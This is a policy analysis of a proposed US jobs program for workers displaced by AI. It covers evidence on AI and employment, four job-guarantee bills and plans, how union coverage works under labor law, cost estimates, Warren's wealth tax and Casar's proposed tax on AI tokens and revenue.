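A company that needs fewer people can usually start by not replacing those who leave, which avoids severance pay and attracts little attention. Layoffs may come later, when business turns down. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the routine jobs the United States had lost to automation and related changes since the 1980s were lost during recessions. The last American recession was in 2020, before capable AI was available to employers.

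The AI boom is also creating jobs, which hides some of its effects. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November and construction added 8,000, and Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping factory employment. Some of those jobs depend on continued building and would disappear if companies stopped investing, even if existing AI systems kept replacing office workers.

The data also lag behind the technology. The Stanford figures end in June 2026, and hiring decisions up to then reflect what employers had learned from earlier models.

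After earlier waves of new technology, people were still employed and real wages were higher, partly because cheaper production led customers to buy more. If AI makes programmers more productive and companies respond by ordering much more software, employment of programmers could recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not predict whether it will. The evidence to date counts against claims that mass job loss has already begun, but it is a much weaker guide to employment in 2029.

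### Who is affected, and whether the jobs would suit them

Software developers and customer service agents are the usual examples of young workers exposed to AI, while home health aides are a common example of those with little exposure. Thompson writes in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the 2025 version of the Stanford study found steady or rising employment for workers like these aides. Julie Gonzales named green infrastructure and healthcare as fields for the party's program, and both involve physical work, on sites or with patients, that is hard for a language model to do. Healthcare employers added 17,000 jobs in November, even though the economy lost jobs overall that month.

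The program would probably send people toward safer work, but whether they would want it depends heavily on which job they lost or failed to get. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2024 put median pay at about $133,000 a year for software developers, $62,000 for electricians, $43,000 for customer service representatives and $35,000 for home health and personal care aides. A customer service agent who became an electrician would typically earn more after several years of apprenticeship. A programmer who became a care aide would lose most of a typical programmer's salary, and a union contract would be unlikely to make up the difference. Nursing pays far better than care work but requires a degree or diploma and a license.

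Women are more exposed to AI than men on average, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, whose work Brookings discusses in its review of the research, found about 6 million workers who were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, for example because they had few savings or transferable skills. They were mostly women in clerical and administrative jobs. Only about one in nine construction workers is a woman, so a program made up mainly of infrastructure jobs would have to recruit very differently from how the construction industry does now to reach these women. A program of care jobs would offer many of them low pay.

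Retraining is easier in some ways for a 23-year-old than for a 50-year-old, who has fewer working years in which to recover the cost and more experience to lose. But many of the young people in the Stanford data have never held the job that AI may have closed to them. If the program admitted only workers laid off because of AI, it would exclude the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

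## How a national program could create and fill union jobs

The platform's single line on jobs leaves open who would qualify for the program, who would employ them and on what terms. Other politicians have written designs that fill in some of those details. None of these designs is the party's own, although several of the sponsors signed the Guarantee. The designs also face a legal obstacle. A program usually can't declare the jobs it pays for to be union jobs, because in the United States a job normally becomes one only after the workers have chosen a union and the union has signed a contract with their employer.

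### Four designs from outside the party

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who signed the Guarantee, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with two other House Democrats in August 2026. Ro Khanna, another signer, cosponsored it two weeks later. The bill would tax large AI companies and create a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would award competitive grants to employers for work in 17 fields, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking site PolicyRisk.

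Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, both of New Jersey, want to test a job guarantee on a smaller scale. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026) would try it in up to 15 areas of high unemployment. The Office of Sen. Cory Booker lists Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, who both signed the party's platform, as cosponsors.

Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts has called for a national job guarantee. She reintroduced her resolution on 17 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). The resolution states a goal and would not create any jobs, even if the House adopted it.

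The fourth design is for one state, California. In May 2026, Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor, published a four-page plan, *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (Steyer, 2026). In it, he promised "a good-paying job with benefits" to every Californian affected by AI.

| Design | Who could get a job | Who would employ them | Lowest pay | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Adults whom grant winners hire | States, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits, unions | The applicable minimum wage | Permanent jobs get priority |
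| Booker and Watson Coleman | Any adult resident of a chosen area | Mostly local bodies and federal agencies | The highest of several floors | Up to three years |
| Pressley | Any adult; part-time work at 16 and 17 | Public employers, run locally | $25 an hour | No limit |
| Steyer | Californians "impacted by AI" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The three congressional proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

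### What a designer has to decide

Steyer's plan has the most direct connection to AI and would be the hardest to administer. A clerk whose layoff notice mentioned AI would have a good claim, but one who lost her job because a rival using AI took her employer's customers would have a harder time proving hers. A graduate who was never hired would have no layoff to cite. Employers would also gain influence over who qualified, because their stated reasons for layoffs would serve as evidence. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representative Sara Jacobs, one of Casar's cosponsors, has backed a separate bill to make large employers report AI-related layoffs. Those reports would help laid-off workers prove their case.

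Casar's bill seems to avoid the problem, since PolicyRisk's summary lists no requirement that applicants have lost work to AI, only that they be adults. Under the New Jersey bill, an area qualifies only if its unemployment rate is at least one and a half times the national rate, which would have meant 6.0% in November 2026. A prosperous city that had lost thousands of office jobs could easily have a lower rate. Applicants must also have lived in the area when it became eligible, so nobody could move there to claim a job.

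The sponsors also differ on whether to promise people jobs or only fund some. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, an article for The American Prospect, Casar (2026) set the goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. His bill would raise the tax, and so the budget, when unemployment rose, but it wouldn't entitle any particular person to a job. Like the party's plank, it is therefore a jobs program. The New Jersey pilot would have to give a job to everyone in the area who applied, and the bill would provide whatever money that took. Pressley wants an "enforceable legal right" to a job, which presumably means that anyone turned away could go to court. The pilot's text includes a review procedure for dismissed participants but not for rejected applicants.

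School districts, clinics and housing authorities already have managers, premises and payrolls, so grants to them could create jobs faster than a new federal agency that hired people directly. But they might use the grants for staff they would have hired anyway. If a city had planned to pay 20 park workers from its own budget and used a federal grant instead, the program would report 20 jobs without adding any. The New Jersey bill bars grant recipients from replacing existing employees or people who would otherwise do similar work. That rule is easier to enforce when a city fires someone than when it leaves a vacancy out of next year's budget.

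All four designs favor work that AI can't easily do, such as child care, elder care, construction or conservation. Casar's list also includes local news, and PolicyRisk reports that a person would have to perform the main duties of every funded job. That condition would stop an employer from spending the grant on an AI system and employing a person in name only.

Many of these jobs require training. The New Jersey bill would pay for up to eight weeks of it before each new job, which might be enough for a classroom aide but not for a nurse or an electrician. Casar's bill would allow up to 20% of the fund to go to training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job-training law. That law expired in 2020 but still receives money, according to the employment law firm Littler (2026). Casar supports retraining but compared relying on it alone during mass unemployment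 to giving swimming lessons to the Titanic's passengers. His point is that training doesn't help much if there are no jobs to fill afterward.

Pay would determine who applied and how much the program disrupted other employers. The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution*, an undated summary of her plan, lists a wage of $25 an hour, and Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports the same figure for the reintroduced version. Her September announcement doesn't mention a wage. Full-time work at $25 an hour comes to $52,000 a year, about $17,000 more than the median for home health and personal care aides. Private care agencies would have to raise wages or lose staff. Pressley wants low-wage employers to face that pressure, but Medicaid pays for much of the country's home care, so the government would bear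 some of the cost.

Casar's bill has a much lower wage floor if the applicable minimum is the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A job with the bill's minimum of 30 hours a week could then pay as little as $11,310 a year, though most states have higher minimums. Workers would also get health insurance comparable to what federal employees receive, which would be worth a good deal to someone on that wage, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

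The New Jersey bill requires the highest of a wage set by reference to another bill (S. 2823), the state or local minimum wage, the prevailing wage for similar work, and the wage in a union contract that covers the job. It also uses S. 2823 as its standard for paid family leave. One bill is unlikely to set both, so one of the references is probably a drafting mistake. The other three wages would still give most participants a reasonable minimum wage.

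A three-year job suits a recession because employers will probably be hiring again by the time the job ends. It is less suitable if AI permanently eliminates a kind of work. The New Jersey bill tries to ease the move to ordinary employment by extending an existing tax credit to employers who hire people who have spent at least three months in the program. The permanent jobs Casar prefers are a better answer to lasting displacement, but they need permanent funding. An employer that lost the next grant competition would have to find the wages elsewhere or cut the position.

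### How a job becomes a union job

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs unions at most private employers. Workers who want a union usually begin by signing cards. If at least 30% of a workplace signs, they can ask for an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Labor Law Overhaul Package Introduced by Senate GOP*. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, runs the election by secret ballot. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, with no minimum turnout, according to the law firm Proskauer. If a majority of the workers sign cards, the employer can recognize the union without an election or insist on one, as the labor law blog OnLabor explained in 2018.

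A union that wins recognition still has to negotiate a contract, and the employer must bargain in good faith but doesn't have to accept any particular terms. Fred Zuckerman, a senior Teamsters union official who supports a bill to shorten the wait, says a first contract takes an average of 458 days, or about 15 months (Gruenberg, 2026, *Defying GOP leaders, House OKs pro-worker Faster Labor Contracts Act*). Only 6% of private-sector workers were union members in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank. If the party's program only matched people with existing vacancies, it would have few private-sector union jobs to offer.

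A worker can hold a union job without joining the union, because a contract covers everyone in the bargaining unit, the group of jobs the union represents. In the 26 states with "right-to-work" laws, private employers and unions can't require workers to pay the union to keep their jobs, and the Supreme Court applied the same rule to all public employers in 2018. Those rules weaken unions' finances, but the contract still sets pay for everyone in the unit.

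The 1935 law doesn't cover some of the work in these designs. It excludes people a family employs in its own home, so an aide hired directly by an elderly client has no federal right to bargain, while an aide who works for a care agency does. It also excludes government employees, whose rights depend on which government employs them. About a third of public employees in the United States have union representation, a much higher share than in the private sector.

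State law determines whether a city or school district can sign a union contract. North Carolina has banned such contracts since 1959. Texas bans them too, with narrow exceptions, mainly for police officers and firefighters. In those states a federal grant could pay for a thousand new city jobs without making any of them union jobs.

Hiring people directly into the federal government would raise different problems. President Trump issued an executive order that removed bargaining rights from most federal workers by classifying their work as national security, according to WTOP's *Senate bill seeks to restore federal workers collective bargaining rights*. The House has passed a bill (text in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 2550*) to cancel the order, and a later president could also withdraw it. Even then, these would not be union jobs in the full sense, because federal law sets the pay for most federal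 jobs and their unions bargain only over other conditions.

### Grants to employers that already have contracts

The simplest way to create union jobs is to add positions where a union already has a contract. If a school district's contract covers all its classroom aides and a grant pays for 50 more, the new aides will normally have the same pay scale and protections as the current ones from their first day. Nobody has to hold a union election or negotiate a first contract. This could work quickly in states such as New York and California, where unions represent many public employees.

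The new jobs have to be covered by the union contract, however. An employer might give grant workers a different title and treat them as temporary trainees outside the bargaining unit. A program can prevent that by requiring equal treatment for people doing similar work. But the closer the new job is to an existing one, the harder it is to show that the employer wouldn't have filled it anyway. A rule against replacing regular staff pushes employers toward new kinds of work, which existing contracts may not cover.

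The larger weakness is that grants to unionized employers would mostly benefit states that already have strong public unions. Congress could require states to allow bargaining for every job it funded, and public transport offers a partial precedent. Since 1964, cities taking federal transit money have had to preserve their workers' existing bargaining rights, including when they took over private bus companies. Some cities in states that restricted public-sector bargaining met the condition by keeping drivers on a private company's payroll. A new jobs program would have to go further and create bargaining rights where none exist. A state could also refuse the money, as several did when Congress offered to expand Medicaid, which would leave its residents without the union jobs.

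### Construction and its special rules

Prevailing-wage laws set pay without involving a union. Under the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, contractors on federally funded construction must pay at least the rate the Labor Department finds standard for each trade in the area. Where union rates are standard, a nonunion electrician on the project earns the union wage, and a nonunion contractor can't win the work by paying less. But that electrician has no union to challenge an unfair dismissal and no contract that continues on the next job. Prevailing-wage laws create better-paid jobs, some of which may be union jobs, but they don't guarantee that any will be.

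A project labor agreement comes much closer to declaring a job union in advance. Unions sign this contract with a building project's developer or main contractor before anyone is hired, and it sets terms for every firm on the site. Federal law makes an exception for construction because building crews form and break up too quickly to hold union elections. In most other industries, an employer cannot legally sign a contract with a union until a majority of the workers have chosen it. A program could therefore use these agreements for building bridges and housing but not for staffing childcare centers or clinics.

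Project labor agreements have limits even in construction. Each agreement ends with its project, and about half the states restrict the power of state and local governments to require one. Nonunion contractors complain that the terms discourage them from bidding, which can reduce competition for the work. Supporters reply that a single agreement prevents strikes and gives large projects a reliable supply of skilled workers.

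Union hiring halls match the platform's wording most closely because they exist to place workers in union jobs. A contractor with a union agreement tells the hall how many workers it needs, and the hall sends people from its list. A hall that controls access to jobs can't legally favor union members over others, but it can rank people by experience in the trade. A laid-off office worker would therefore start behind every experienced electrician waiting for work.

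Apprenticeships let beginners earn a wage while they learn a trade, typically starting at around half the full rate, and union programs lead to jobs under union contracts. An electrician usually takes four or five years to qualify. Places are limited because each apprentice needs a job and experienced workers to learn from, so money for classrooms alone wouldn't create many more. Public building work could create more places if contractors had to give apprentices a share of the hours. Congress used that approach in 2022 when it offered larger clean-energy tax credits to projects that employed apprentices and paid prevailing wages.

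### Neutrality as a condition of grants

For childcare, care work and other private services, the most promising grant condition is employer neutrality. An employer that accepted a grant would promise not to campaign against a union, and might also agree to recognize one once a majority of workers had signed union cards. This would remove a major obstacle to organizing and still leave the decision to workers. The 2020 pandemic relief law included a neutrality condition for one kind of business loan, but the main lending program that followed didn't use it.

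The training money in Casar's bill would come with a weaker rule than a neutrality condition, which would prevent an employer from running an anti-union campaign. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act forbids recipients from using its funds to promote or deter union organizing, but an employer could still pay for an anti-union campaign with other money.

Employer neutrality doesn't guarantee a union, because the workers may not want one, and it doesn't guarantee a contract soon enough to matter. If workers at a new employer in a three-year program voted to unionize on the first day and then waited the average time for a first contract, more than 40% of the program would be over before the contract began, and a realistic campaign would take longer.

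The House passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act in June 2026 by 230 votes to 193, with 20 Republicans in favor. It would require employers to start bargaining within 10 days. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 90 days, they would go to mediation and then arbitration, and the arbitrators could impose a two-year contract. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects in *Faster Labor Contracts Act* (2026) that the government would be writing contracts without the workers' consent, and warns that workers could lose their vote on their own terms of employment. That is a fair description of an imposed contract, though workers without a contract don't usually vote on their terms either. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Gruenberg, writing for the left-wing site People's World, expected Trump to veto it if it reached him.

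Arbitration was one part of a larger bill, the PRO Act, which would also ban compulsory anti-union meetings and raise the fines for breaking labor law. Common Dreams' *'Hell Yes'* (2026) reported in November that Democrats had made passing it a priority for the next Congress, which Casar welcomed. Because enforcement is weak, a neutrality rule would depend on a reform like this or on the Labor Department withdrawing grants from offenders. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, accuses Trump of destroying the labor board's independence. She used to be the top lawyer at the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, so she has a side in the dispute.

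Some labor advocates want to replace bargaining one workplace at a time with sectoral bargaining, in which a single agreement covers an industry. A childcare job created by a program would then be a union job from the first day. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes sectoral bargaining mainly to give workers more influence over how employers use AI. It also proposes industry boards that set minimum standards. A few states already have such boards, but they work by government order, so they raise pay without giving workers a union contract. National sectoral bargaining would change American labor law much more than the jobs program itself would.

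### What the four designs require about unions

The New Jersey pilot has the clearest union requirement. If similar employees at the workplace already have a union, participants must join the same bargaining unit and come under its contract. They must receive at least the contract wage, and the program can't impair existing agreements. These rules also protect regular employees, since a city couldn't use participants as cheaper substitutes. Where there is no union, participants would be placed in nonunion jobs, and the bill has no provisions for creating a union or for employer neutrality.

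Casar's bill is less clear. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) lists unions among the organizations that could receive grants, but mentions no requirement that the funded jobs be union jobs. PolicyRisk's summary mentions none either. The official record shows that the bill cites two sections of the National Labor Relations Act, one of which contains the right to organize. The citation suggests some protection for organizing, but the right to organize doesn't guarantee a union contract. A grant to a union wouldn't guarantee union jobs either, because the union might spend it on a training center whose graduates go to work for nonunion employers.

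The bill may still produce many union jobs. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, whose members work for the kinds of schools, hospitals and local governments that would apply for grants. Both unions would gain members if those employers hired more people under existing union contracts. To match the party's promise more closely, a sponsor could give preference to employers with union contracts and require the rest to stay neutral when workers try to unionize.

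Pressley's summary says workers could join public-sector unions and bargain over pay and conditions. The headline of her September announcement goes further, advertising "Good-Paying Union Jobs." The jobs would fit that description only if workers joined unions and won contracts, which would take time even under a favorable law. If local governments were the legal employers, Congress would also have to overcome bans on public-sector bargaining in states such as North Carolina, a problem the summary doesn't address.

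Steyer proposed a new state agency, the AI Worker Protection Administration, that would bring union leaders together with academics and technologists to adopt rules on AI at work. He also promised to invest heavily in apprenticeships. His plan does not require union coverage, although many of the public employees he proposed to fund could bargain collectively under California law.

### One laid-off worker under two designs

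Suppose a 45-year-old customer service representative in Ohio earned $43,000, roughly the national median for her occupation, until her employer replaced her team with an AI system. Under the New Jersey bill, she would get nothing if her county's unemployment rate was below the threshold or if the county wasn't among the 15 areas chosen.

If she did live in a chosen county, she could apply for a job through the program's website and would be guaranteed one. The county might place her in its senior services office, where the clerks already had a union. She would join their bargaining unit immediately and earn at least the contract rate, with health insurance and up to eight weeks of paid training. But if she joined a year after the county received its grant, she would have at most two years before the program ended. A private employer that hired her soon afterward could claim the tax credit.

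Under Casar's bill she could live anywhere in the state and apparently wouldn't have to prove that she had lost her job to AI. She would need to find an employer with a grant and a vacancy, and someone else might get the job. If a nonprofit won a grant for 40 childcare positions and hired her for 30 hours a week at $18 an hour, she would earn about $28,000 a year, a third less than before, and get health insurance and paid leave. The job might be permanent if the funding lasted.

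She and her colleagues would decide whether it became a union job. Twelve of the 40 would have to sign cards to get an election, and if 30 voted, the union would need 16 votes. If the campaign took three months and the first contract took the average time, she would be covered about a year and a half after the organizing began. If a school district had instead used a grant to hire her as a classroom aide, an existing union contract could have covered her from the start.

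In San Antonio, part of which Casar represents, her options would be reversed. Texas law would bar the school district from signing a union contract with its aides, but staff at a nonprofit childcare center could still organize under federal law.

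## Who would pay: taxes on wealth and taxes on AI

The Working Families Party hasn't published a cost for its jobs program, and its entire funding plan is "Tax the rich." At $25 an hour, the wage in Ayanna Pressley's plan for a job guarantee, one million full-time jobs would cost about $70 billion a year. A wealth tax like Elizabeth Warren's could cover that if the courts allowed it, but the party wants the same money for healthcare and childcare. Greg Casar's tax on AI companies would at first raise far too little to pay for a million jobs.

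### What a job costs

On top of $52,000 a year in wages, the employer would owe about $4,000 in payroll tax and spend roughly $8,000 on health insurance for a single worker. Another $6,000 for supervision, equipment and training brings the total to $70,000. The real figure would probably be higher, because a childcare center also needs rooms and a building crew needs materials.

Five million such jobs would cost $350 billion a year, a little over 1% of the country's economic output. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, so the program could employ nearly three-quarters of them. It would be much too small if unemployment would otherwise reach the 10% to 20% that Dario Amodei has warned about. Holding unemployment at 4% would then take between 10 and 27 million jobs, costing $700 billion to $1.9 trillion a year.

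Economists published several estimates of what a job guarantee would cost in 2017 and 2018, when the idea was popular among Democrats preparing to run for president. The Center for American Progress estimated the cost of 4.4 million jobs paying $15 an hour. Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton, writing for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, estimated the cost of a full guarantee employing the equivalent of 9.7 million full-time workers.

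| Estimate | Jobs | Cost per job | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress, 2017 | 4.4 million | $36,000 | $158 billion |
| Paul, Darity and Hamilton, 2018 | 9.7 million | $56,000 | $543 billion |
| Small program at $25 an hour | 1 million | $70,000 | $70 billion |
| Large program at $25 an hour | 5 million | $70,000 | $350 billion |

The older figures assume lower wages, and the first covers little beyond wages and payroll tax. At $70,000 each, the 9.7 million jobs would cost about $680 billion a year.

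Even that may be too low for a guarantee at Pressley's wage of $25 an hour. The median American employee earned $23.80 an hour in May 2024, so $25 would have been a raise for roughly half the workforce. Many would stay in their jobs, especially if their employers raised wages to keep them, but anyone who wanted to switch would have a legal right to. The cost would therefore depend on how many employed people applied as well as on unemployment.

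### Gross and net cost

All of these are gross costs, the total the government would spend before subtracting the taxes it would collect and the benefits it would no longer pay. A single worker earning $52,000 owes about $4,000 in federal income tax for 2026, and she and her employer together owe about $8,000 in payroll taxes. The Treasury would recover about $12,000 of the $70,000, and it would save a bit more if she no longer needed food stamps or Medicaid.

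The government gets those savings only if she would otherwise have had no job. If the program hired her away from a private care agency that paid $35,000, the government would already have been collecting tax on most of her pay. With unemployment at 4%, a large program would hire many people who already had jobs, and its net cost would be close to its gross cost.

Supporters sometimes give much lower net figures. In 2018 Randall Wray, Stephanie Kelton and colleagues at the Levy Economics Institute estimated that a guarantee at $15 an hour would employ about 15 million people for a net cost of roughly 1% to 1.5% of GDP a year. In their model, participants' spending leads private businesses to hire several million more people, who also pay tax. That is plausible in a deep recession, but when few people are looking for work, more of the extra spending would go into higher prices.

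### Warren's wealth tax

An income tax applies to what a person receives in a year, while a wealth tax applies to what she owns minus what she owes, even if she sold nothing. The difference matters a lot for the very rich, because their income is mostly growth in the value of their shares. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that the government doesn't tax that growth until the owner sells, and never taxes it if she holds the shares until she dies.

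Warren's 2021 bill would have taxed net worth between $50 million and $1 billion at 2% a year and anything above that at 3%. A household with $100 million would have paid $1 million a year, and one with $2 billion would have paid $49 million. The New Republic described the party's version as a tax on billionaires. A tax that applied only to billionaires would leave out the household with $100 million and bring in less.

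Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at Berkeley who advised Warren, estimated that the 2021 version would raise about $3 trillion over ten years from roughly 100,000 households. That is about $300 billion a year, enough for 4.3 million jobs at $70,000. The largest fortunes have grown since then, so the same rates would probably raise more today.

The estimate depends on how much wealth owners could hide or undervalue. For an earlier version of the tax, Saez and Zucman assumed a loss of 15%. The economists Lawrence Summers and Natasha Sarin thought this far too optimistic, because rich families already use trusts and low valuations to avoid much of the estate tax. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2019 that a version with higher rates would raise $2.7 trillion over ten years, while Warren's campaign expected $3.75 trillion.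 Europe's experience is another reason for doubt, since twelve rich countries had wealth taxes in 1990 and only four still did in 2017.

Supporters reply that those taxes were easier to escape. A rich Swede could move to London and stop owing Swedish wealth tax, but the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Warren's bill would also take 40% of the net worth of very rich people who gave up their citizenship, and it would require the tax authorities to audit at least 30% of households that owed the tax. These rules would help more against people who leave than against owners who report that their private company is worth half its true value.

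The constitutional problem is more serious because it could reduce the revenue to zero. Article I requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts only income taxes. If a wealth tax counts as direct, two states with equal populations would have to pay the same total even if one had twice as much taxable wealth. The tax rate in the poorer state would then have to be twice as high, which no Congress would accept.

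Defenders of a wealth tax argue that the framers meant "direct" taxes to include only taxes on land and taxes per head. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies and declined to rule on taxes on wealth. But four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions arguing that Congress can't tax a gain as income until someone has realized it, which suggests they would be hostile to a wealth tax. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, favors taxing wealth, but its *A New Framework for Corporate Taxes* lists a wealth tax among policies that "lack resilience" in the face of hostile courts and future Congresses. If the Court struck down the tax after a jobs program had started hiring, the government would have to borrow the money or lay people off.

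### One tax, five promises

The money would have to fund the other four planks as well as the jobs plank. The Urban Institute, a Washington research group, estimated in 2019 that a generous single-payer health system would add $34 trillion to federal spending over ten years. That is more than eleven times what Saez and Zucman expected from Warren's tax. Most of this spending would replace premiums and bills that families and employers already pay, but the government would still have to raise the money. As a presidential candidate in 2019, Warren doubled her proposed rate on billionaires to 6% to help fund healthcare and still needed several other large sources of money.

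Childcare is much cheaper than healthcare for everyone. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, put Warren's 2019 childcare plan at about $70 billion a year, the same as the cost of a million jobs. A wealth tax could plausibly fund both the jobs and the childcare, but it couldn't also fund healthcare for everyone.

The New Republic asked Julie Gonzales whether a billionaire tax would cover all the new costs. She answered that a government spending billions on wars and immigration enforcement clearly had plenty of money. Her argument is about priorities and implies cutting other spending, but the platform doesn't mention cuts.

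In a May 2026 article in TIME, Warren, one of the platform's best-known signers, went on to call for taxing AI companies and data centers along with a wealth tax, according to Common Dreams. The money would go to healthcare, education, unemployment insurance and "a new jobs guarantee", which is a larger promise than the party's jobs plank.

### How Casar's AI tax would work

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would put an annual tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Each company would work out two amounts and pay the larger, according to PolicyRisk:

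- A token-based amount, which is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. Tokens are the small units of text or data that AI companies use to measure and bill for use.
- A transaction-based amount, which is 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

For a company that sells everything at market price, 3% of what customers pay will be more than 2% of the tokens' value. If it processes $100 million worth of tokens and customers pay $100 million for them, it owes $3 million rather than $2 million. The token-based amount applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company charges. A company that processed $200 million worth of tokens but charged $100 million, because it gave half its service away to attract users, would owe 2% of the tokens' value, or $4 million.

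How much that second measure would tax depends on which tokens it covers, and descriptions of it differ. PolicyRisk refers to tokens a company processes, which could include free and internal use. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes the value of the tokens companies sell. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) mentions only input tokens, the text that goes into a model. A tax on those alone would leave out the model's answers.

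Open-weight models need a separate rule because anyone can download and run them, so there may be no sale to tax. Casar's office says a company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Applying that rule would involve proving that AI replaced someone, a difficulty the rest of the bill mostly avoids. A company could say that the model only helped its staff and that they left for unrelated reasons.

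The 2% and 3% rates would apply while the U-4 unemployment rate was 5% or lower. U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work, is usually a few tenths of a point above the main unemployment rate, now 4.0%, so the starting rates would apply today. Above 5%, a formula would raise both rates as U-4 rose. The increase would apply whatever caused the unemployment, so an oil shock or a banking crisis could also raise the tax on AI companies. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

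### What it would raise

Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would total $68 billion. If the 3% tax applied to all of that, it would raise $2.04 billion, enough for about 29,000 jobs at $70,000 each. The bill would allow up to a fifth of the money to go to training. If the full fifth did, the rest would fund about 23,000 jobs.

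If unemployment rose to 8% and the formula doubled the rate to 6%, Anthropic would pay $4.1 billion on the same revenue, enough for 58,000 jobs. The doubling is an illustration, since the sponsors' summary doesn't give the higher rates. But about 6.8 million more people would be out of work than at 4% unemployment, so the extra money would fund jobs for fewer than one in a hundred of them.

Anthropic is only one company, and its revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If AI companies together had ten times Anthropic's current revenue, a 6% tax would raise $41 billion a year and fund almost 600,000 jobs. But jobs for all 6.8 million people would cost $476 billion, which would require a 70% tax.

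The shortfall is hard to avoid because companies buy AI when it is cheaper than people. Suppose an employer replaces a customer service representative who earned $43,000 a year with a system that costs $10,000 a year. The 3% tax on that system would raise $300 a year, so it would take about 233 such replacements to pay for one job at $70,000. The real ratio would be better because the tax would also apply to the many uses of AI that replace nobody. Even so, meeting Casar's stated goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them would require a far higher tax rate or a second source of money.

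Revenue from the tax would rise and fall with AI sales, whatever happened to jobs. Anthropic's sales rose twelvefold during a year in which unemployment stayed low. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, therefore isn't quite right when she argues in the sponsors' announcement that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. The tax could build up a fund before many people needed it, which is a point in the bill's favor.

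### The case for taxing AI use

Casar argued in May 2026 that the tax system rewards employers for automating. An employer pays payroll tax on wages but not on AI. In the example above, the company would save about $3,300 a year in payroll tax by replacing its representative. The starting AI tax would offset $300 of that. The company would still have its main incentive to replace her, the $33,000 difference between her wage and the price of the system.

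OnLabor reports that Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater also want a consumption tax on tokens and robots, because they see the price of a token as a kind of wage for machine labor. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labor faced an effective tax rate of about 25%, while equipment and software faced about 5%.

Adam Michel, a tax specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes this in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. He points out that a company deducts wages in full in the year it pays them, so letting it deduct a machine in full at once treats the two equally. He also argues that workers bear most of the payroll tax through lower pay, so the tax gives employers no reason to prefer machines. He says the figure for equipment is low mostly because it doesn't account for tax that companies pay later.

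Wamhoff and colleagues argue that the same rules favor machines over workers. A company that borrows $500,000 for a machine and repays the loan over ten years can deduct the whole price in the first year, plus the interest each year, while an employer that pays a worker $500,000 over the same period deducts the wages year by year. Both sides are right about their own example, and the loan explains the difference. The advantage goes to companies that build data centers. It matters little to an employer that rents AI by the token, because that employer deducts the cost as it pays, just as it does with wages. For that employer, the remaining tax difference between AI and workers is payroll tax. Michel's claim that workers bear this tax is least convincing for those on the minimum wage, whose pay can't legally fall to absorb it.

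Casar's second argument is that tax revenue would grow along with AI use, even before AI companies made profits. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and a tax on profits collects little from a company that is losing money. A 3% tax on its sales that quarter would have collected about $510 million. It would also have nearly doubled the loss, which is why companies tend to prefer taxes on profits.

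Amodei also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the proceeds "redistributed in some way". The rate is the same as Casar's, but Amodei didn't tie the money to jobs. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called the tax a reasonable solution though it was against his own economic interest. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune's question about whether they support the proposed taxes.

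### Objections and replies

Most economists who object to the tax start by arguing that it would slow the adoption of AI. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues that taxing computing power would slow productivity growth, which had been disappointing for decades. Casar accepts that his tax might slow adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because delayed layoffs give workers time to adapt.

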